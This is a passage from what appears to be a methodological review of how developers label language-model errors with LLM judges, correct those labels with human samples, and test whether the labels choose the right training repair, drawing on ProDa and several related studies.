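Xu and colleagues designed the method for labels with a natural order, such as grades, and distinguish near misses from larger ones. Knowledge gaps and composition failures have no such order, but a developer can still ask a second pair of people to label the sample. If 20 of 200 sampled errors are unclear, the share of knowledge gaps in the sample can differ by 10 percentage points depending on how people label them, and a confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty. The developer should calculate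 the corrected share twice, once with all the unclear cases labeled as knowledge gaps and once with all of them labeled as composition failures.

Adding a separate label for artefacts would require a larger correction formula. Lee and colleagues replace s and t with a table of how often the judge gives each label for each true cause. With three labels, the developer must estimate six error rates instead of two. In their simulation with six labels and 200 human-labelled items, the correction brought the counts closer to the truth but made them vary more between runs. If some labels are rare, the developer may need to have people label more items, or may have to merge the rare labels.

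### What to report

Fiedler provides a checklist for results based on language-model judges. Adapted to error diagnosis, it means a report should state:

- how many errors the judge labelled, how many it left unlabelled, and how many artefacts people removed
- how many errors people labelled, how they chose the sample, and what evidence they saw
- the full confusion table, which compares the judge's labels with the human ones, and the number of unclear cases
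- s, t and s + t − 1, each with an interval
- the raw share, the corrected share and the method of correction
- the 95% interval for the corrected share, and whether it includes the uncertainty from the human sample
- for comparisons, a separate confusion table for each model and an interval for the difference.

For the hypothetical judge that overuses "knowledge gap", the main result could read: "The judge labelled 33% of 4,602 errors as knowledge gaps. Using human labels for 200 randomly chosen errors, we estimate the true share at 14% (PPI++, 95% interval 10–19%). Another 202 errors have no label."

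## Testing whether the label picks the right repair

Developers diagnose errors to decide what to change, so a label is useful if it predicts which repair will work better. Even an accurate label can fail to do this. Suppose training on facts fixes 40% of a model's knowledge gaps and 30% of its composition failures, while training on worked reasoning fixes 20% of each. The developer should then train on facts whichever label an error has.

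Almost any relevant training data might raise the score, so a higher score after the repair doesn't by itself show that the label picked the right repair. The developer also has to try the other label's repair on some of the errors and compare the results.

### ProDa's two repairs

For each labelled error, ProDa has a language model write 20 training items, using one of two sets of instructions depending on the label. For a knowledge gap, an open-ended answer must define the concept, list its key attributes, apply it and contrast it with related concepts. An item about the Eiffel Tower might contrast its completion on 31 March with its opening on 15 May. For a composition failure, the answer must work through at least three steps, each citing a fact and explaining why the step is needed.

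The two repairs overlap because a worked comparison of two dates also states the dates. ProDa's judge labelled the trade-law error about a panel's ruling as a capability deficit, and the retrained model then answered correctly. But the worked reasoning used for retraining probably also stated what the panel had decided, so the correct answer doesn't show which label was right.

Pan and colleagues applied the procedure to nine models. The table gives the share of benchmark questions each model answered correctly.

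| Model | Before repair | After repair | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.35% | 63.02% | 32.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 50.42% | 67.87% | 17.45 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 70.12% | 76.30% | 6.18 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 65.86% | 70.79% | 4.93 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 72.25% | 75.97% | 3.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 76.54% | 78.84% | 2.30 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 77.35% | 79.52% | 2.17 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 65.79% | 67.46% | 1.67 |
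| Qwen-3-14B | 76.44% | 77.21% | 0.77 |

Every model improved. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most, 32.67 points, but much of that gain probably came from learning the answer format. Pan and colleagues attribute the model's low first score to its inability to follow the format, and they credit the repairs with teaching it the format as well as missing facts. The official instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 60.65% without any of ProDa's data, which supports this explanation.

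### What else could explain the gains

The repairs were based on errors from the same benchmark that later measured the gain. The instructions for knowledge gaps include the model's wrong answer and require the writer to check whether each new item would have prevented that mistake. The first-round training data contained no whole chains, which kept that data separate from the benchmark questions. The repairs weaken that separation because they are meant to teach what particular benchmark questions require.

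Even so, most of the errors remained. After the repair, Qwen-2.5-7B answered about 690 more questions correctly, a net gain equal to 14% of its 4,804 original errors. The training may have fixed more errors than this and caused some new ones.

The repairs also gave the models more practice with the format of the test. Nearly all of Qwen-2.5-7B's errors were on questions with several correct options. Only 10,881 of the 160,000 first-round training items (6.8%) had that format, compared with 30% of the repair items. For this model's 4,602 labelled errors, ProDa would write about 27,600 such items. If the model tended to select every option, this practice could have helped whatever the labels were.

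The amount of training data per discipline changed too. In the first round, each of the 16 disciplines had 10,000 items. In the second, ProDa kept the total at 160,000 but divided it according to each discipline's share of the errors, and filled the rest with first-round items on other relations. Astronomy has only 200 benchmark questions and therefore few errors. For Qwen-2.5-7B, its allocation fell to about 2,500 items, while physics rose to about 11,800. Five of the nine models then did worse in astronomy, by up to 7 points. Some of that could be chance with so few questions, but the amount of data may also have affected the scores separately from the diagnosis.

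Pan and colleagues also leave it unclear how much training the repaired models had. They describe the method as starting each model again from its base version, with a training set of the original size, but when they report the results, they say the first-round model was trained further on the original data plus the repairs. If the second description is correct, some of the gain could come from extra training.

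A control run of ProDa could swap the repairs, giving every knowledge gap the reasoning repair and every composition failure the factual one. The models would still get practice with the format, the new division between subjects, and items based on their own errors, so any remaining advantage for the original labels would be evidence that the labels mattered. Pan and colleagues report no run with swapped or shuffled labels.

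### The evidence in ProDa's favour

Pan and colleagues compared ProDa's repair data with data from three other generators, using Qwen-2.5-7B throughout. With 1,000 ProDa items per discipline, the model scored 68.72%. The best result from any other generator was 68.12%, with 2,000 items per discipline from Alpaca, which has a language model write its own training questions. At 5,000 items per discipline, the model scored 72.11% with ProDa's data and 56.18% with the strongest competitor's.

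A comparison within ProDa is more informative, because both sets of data come from the same textbooks. The 1,000 repair items per discipline produced a higher score than the 10,000 first-round items (68.72% against 65.86%). Data written in response to a model's errors can evidently help more per item than data written without them. But besides having labels, the repair data differ from the first-round data in format and closeness to the test, so the comparison can't isolate the labels' effect.

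The repairs also did little damage to scores on general benchmarks. On 12 subjects from MMLU, eight of the nine repaired models scored at least as high as their base versions. The same was true on six subjects from C-Eval, a Chinese benchmark. The main exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose C-Eval score fell from 60.64% to 49.54% in the first round of training and recovered only to 50.23% after the repair. These results make it less likely that ProDa raised scores on its own benchmark at the expense of general ability, but repairs based on wrong labels might have done just as little damage.

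### Removing or mismatching the label

Some studies of other systems come closer to testing the label itself. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) describes a tool for repairing the failures of systems that search for documents before answering. When the researchers replaced its repairs for each type of error with one generic repair, the improvement in exactly correct answers shrank by 7 to 11 points. The generic repair would, for example, search for more documents when only the answer's format was wrong. This shows that sorting errors can matter when the wrong repair is plainly useless. ProDa's two repairs are much more alike, so confusing them may do less harm.

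*Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) describes models trained to correct several kinds of planted error in proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Models trained on all the kinds together performed only modestly differently from models trained on each kind separately. The paper suggests that the kinds of error have much in common. If knowledge gaps and composition failures also have much in common, a mixture of both repairs might work about as well as sorting the errors first.

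In *KSOD*, Li and Hu (2025) supplied a model with two kinds of knowledge and tested each on two tasks. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 four examples in which a model had joined sentences badly, and both attributed the errors to missing knowledge of how sentences relate, such as by cause or contrast. Li and Hu then trained one small add-on to teach such relations and another to teach types of grammatical error. Before using an add-on, they checked whether training it had separated the categories it was meant to teach. They took such separation as a sign that the model had lacked that knowledge.

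| Model and task | No add-on | Sentence relations | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, joining sentences | 43.89 | 45.13 | 44.65 |
| Qwen, joining sentences | 43.41 | 43.81 | 44.04 |
| Llama, correcting grammar | 37.14 | 36.49 | 37.74 |
| Qwen, correcting grammar | 31.03 | 30.97 | 31.34 |

The matching add-on improved the score in all four comparisons and beat the other add-on in three. The exception was Qwen on joining sentences, where the grammar add-on gained 0.63 points and the matching one gained 0.40. Someone who tested only the matching add-on would have taken its gain as confirmation of the diagnosis. The differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them.

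### Matched and unmatched repairs for agents

The largest such comparison is by Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*. They studied agents on nine benchmarks and changed one part of the system at a time. Instead of retraining the model, they tried four changes:

- a skill, which is a set of reusable written instructions added to the prompt
- a richer harness, where the harness is the software that presents the task, connects the model to tools and handles its output, and the richer version also reports errors and allows up to three retries
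- a larger budget of text, turns and time
- a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, in place of the original Qwen3.5-9B.

They labelled each failure from its own record and fixed the label before looking at how any repair had performed. They also decided in advance which repair matched each label. Procedural failures, such as making a payment without checking a required condition, matched a skill. Execution failures, which include failed tool calls and answers in the wrong format, matched the richer harness. Capability failures, which cover missing facts, bad reasoning and refusals to answer, matched the stronger model.

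The table shows how often each change led to success on 748 failed tasks.

| Failure | Matched repair | Same setup again | Skill | Richer harness | Larger budget | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural (53) | Skill | 9.4% | 20.8% | 9.4% | 3.8% | 37.7% |
| Execution (428) | Richer harness | 4.3% | 18.4% | 33.5% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Capability (267) | Stronger model | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 65.5% |

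For capability failures, the matched repair succeeded 64.54 points more often than the average of the other three. For execution failures the advantage was 9.58 points, with a 95% interval of 4.77 to 13.93. For procedural failures it was 3.77 points, with an interval from −5.66 to 14.47, so the skill had no clear advantage.

The stronger model was the best repair for all three kinds of failure, so a developer who could afford it wouldn't need the labels. The labels are more useful to a developer who must keep the same model. Among the other repairs, the skill did best on procedural failures and the harness did best on execution failures, where it beat the skill by 15 points. Useful labels should produce this pattern, although the procedural result is based on 53 failures from one benchmark.

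Some of the harness's success was an artefact, because nearly all the failures it fixed on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages, were answers in the wrong format. A visible sign of failure, such as a missing answer field, is a simpler feature than the cause, and it also predicted whether the harness would help. On SQuAD, the harness fixed 76.9% of failures with a visible sign and 1.3% of those without one.

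### Checking the labels behind the comparison

All 267 capability failures come from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with no supporting text. The labeling rule counts a wrong answer as missing knowledge and a refusal as abstention. An author of the study checked 120 of these labels and confirmed 119. The rule is easy to apply consistently because little besides missing knowledge can cause a wrong answer to a question that asks for a single fact.

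A separate experiment supports the diagnosis. Qwen3.5-9B answered 5.0% of 300 SimpleQA questions correctly on its own, 6.3% with a skill containing facts from its training questions, and 72.0% when the prompt included passages from the sources cited for each question. Adding the passages is a form of supplied-piece test, and the result shows that missing information was the main obstacle and that a developer can repair such failures without replacing the model.

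The labels were less reliable on the other benchmarks. The author agreed with the exact cause in only 37 of 80 cases, a kappa of 0.33. But several causes lead to the same repair, so some wrong labels still led to the right one. In 51 (81%) of the 63 cases where the author could determine a cause, the original label and the author's led to the same repair. The check was less independent than a blind comparison, because a language model proposed the author's labels and the author accepted all 200 proposals.

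When Jin and colleagues allowed for the observed labelling mistakes, the advantage for capability failures fell from 64.54 to 34.8 points, while the advantage for execution failures stayed at about 10. Both advantages remained clearly above zero. These results cover only the 56.5% of failures that received a label, and the same repairs had less effect on the unlabelled ones.

The researchers excluded one benchmark, a set of research-level mathematics questions. Qwen3.5-9B had labelled the failures on it, including some of its own. A second judge, GPT-6-sol, relabelled all 305, and the two judges agreed little more than chance would predict (kappa 0.08). In 125 cases the record contained only the final answer. The judges agreed on 90% of these, but kappa was zero because both labelled almost all of them reasoning failures. ProDa's judge also sees only the answer, so it could have labelled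 most failures capability deficits in the same way, without any evidence of the cause.

Excluding the mathematics benchmark also limits what the study can establish about knowledge gaps and composition failures, because that benchmark supplied all the labelled reasoning failures. Without it, the capability group contained only missing facts and refusals. The study therefore supports matching repairs to causes in general, but it doesn't test whether supplying facts repairs knowledge gaps better than worked reasoning does.

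Many of the labels also correlate with particular benchmarks, so a label may predict the right repair only because it identifies the benchmark. On the two benchmarks varied enough to check, the label was still associated with which change helped (p = 0.0002). But adding the label to a prediction based on the benchmark and the model improved the prediction only slightly.

That was not enough to choose repairs case by case. Jin and colleagues tried predicting the likely cause of failure from the text of each task and choosing a skill and harness to match. This scored 40.10%, while using one fixed combination for every task scored 45.29%. Predicting a failure is harder than diagnosing one that has already happened, so the result doesn't rule out choosing repairs better after a failure.

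A small trial worked better. The researchers ran both Qwen3.5-9B and a stronger model on 20 tasks from a benchmark and switched the whole benchmark to the stronger model only if it scored higher. This reached 57.4, versus 53.5 for always using GPT-5.6-sol, at 36% lower cost. A developer choosing between two kinds of training data could similarly train a small version on each and compare them.

### The missing experiment

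To find out whether the two labels pick the right training data, a developer could run the following experiment:

1. Collect errors that recur when the model repeats the question, remove the artefacts, and label the rest with component tests and supplied-piece tests. Have the judge label the same errors separately.
2. Set aside new test questions before anyone writes a repair.
3. Write both repairs for every error, with the same number of items, the same mix of formats and about the same amount of text.
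4. Build several training sets that differ only in which of the two repairs each error receives.
5. Train the same base model on each set, several times with different random seeds, and test every version on the new questions.

Step 3 needs to match the amount of text as well as the number of items. ProDa's instructions call for open-ended answers of at least four to six sentences for knowledge gaps and two to four for composition failures, so swapping the labels would also change the amount of text. The model that writes the repairs shouldn't see the judge's explanation, because a note that the model being diagnosed "failed in multi-step reasoning" would reveal the original label and could influence the repair written under the swapped one.

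The new questions need to be kept separate from the material used to diagnose and repair the model. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a suitable way to do this for a model that reads text in images. The model's developers kept the validation sources, and everything derived from them, out of the error analysis, the writing of new data and the training. ProDa uses only about a third of its chains for its benchmark, which leaves plenty for new questions.

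A factual repair cannot help, however, if the new chains share nothing with the old ones. Teaching a model when builders finished the Eiffel Tower can only improve its answers to questions that depend on that date. For knowledge gaps, the test should use the same fact in a new chain, for instance by asking whether the tower was finished before Ludwig Wittgenstein was born on 26 April 1889. A model that still uses the tower's opening date, 15 May, would answer "no". For composition failures, the test should require the same kind of comparison with different events, whose dates the model already gives reliably.

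The next table shows the expected results if the matching repair leads to correct answers on 40% of the new questions and the other repair on 30%, assuming one-third of the errors are knowledge gaps.

| How each error gets its repair | Errors with the matching repair | New questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 100% | 40% |
| Judge's label, right 80% of the time | 80% | 38% |
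| Reasoning repair for every error | 67% | 37% |
| Random label, in the true proportions | 56% | 36% |
| Swapped label | 0% | 30% |

Random labels are right more than half the time here because one cause is more common, so comparing correct labels with swapped ones is the most sensitive test of whether the cause matters. To decide whether the judge is worth using, the developer should compare its labels with giving every error the same repair. In this example, the judge's advantage is little more than one point, even though it is right 80% of the time.

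If each version is tested on different questions, about 350 questions per version would usually be enough to detect the 10-point difference between correct and swapped labels. Detecting the difference between using the judge's labels and using a single repair would take more than 20,000 per version. Testing every version on the same questions reduces these numbers, but differences between training runs add uncertainty that more questions can't remove.

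The experiment also needs a version trained on the same amount of ordinary first-round data, with no repairs, to show what the repairs add. *RESCUE* (2026) shows why a random control is useful. It fixes recurring mistakes on school-level word problems by switching off small parts of a model. For one kind of mistake in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off the parts it had identified raised accuracy to 95%. When the same procedure started from ten random selections of the same size, all ten scored 0%, so the procedure alone couldn't explain the improvement.

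The possible results of the label experiment would lead to different conclusions:

| Result on the new questions | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Correct labels do best and swapped labels worst | The cause helps determine which repair works |
| Correct, random and swapped labels all beat ordinary data by about the same amount | Both repairs help, and choosing between them adds little |
| Correct labels beat a single repair for all errors, but the judge's labels don't | The cause matters, but the judge isn't accurate enough to use |
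| Swapped labels do best | Each repair helps more with the other cause, or the tests assigned the causes wrongly |
| No version beats ordinary data, although scores rise on the original benchmark | The repairs taught the model about particular questions |

The developer should also report the results separately for each cause. Together, the versions with correct and swapped labels show how well each repair works on each kind of error. If the factual repair works better on knowledge gaps and the reasoning repair works better on composition failures, the label is useful. If one repair works better on both, the developer can use it for every error and skip the diagnosis.

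A team like ProDa's could run this experiment. It would take 18 training runs on one small model, three for each of six training sets. Pan and colleagues have already trained nine models twice, including some with 32 billion parameters.
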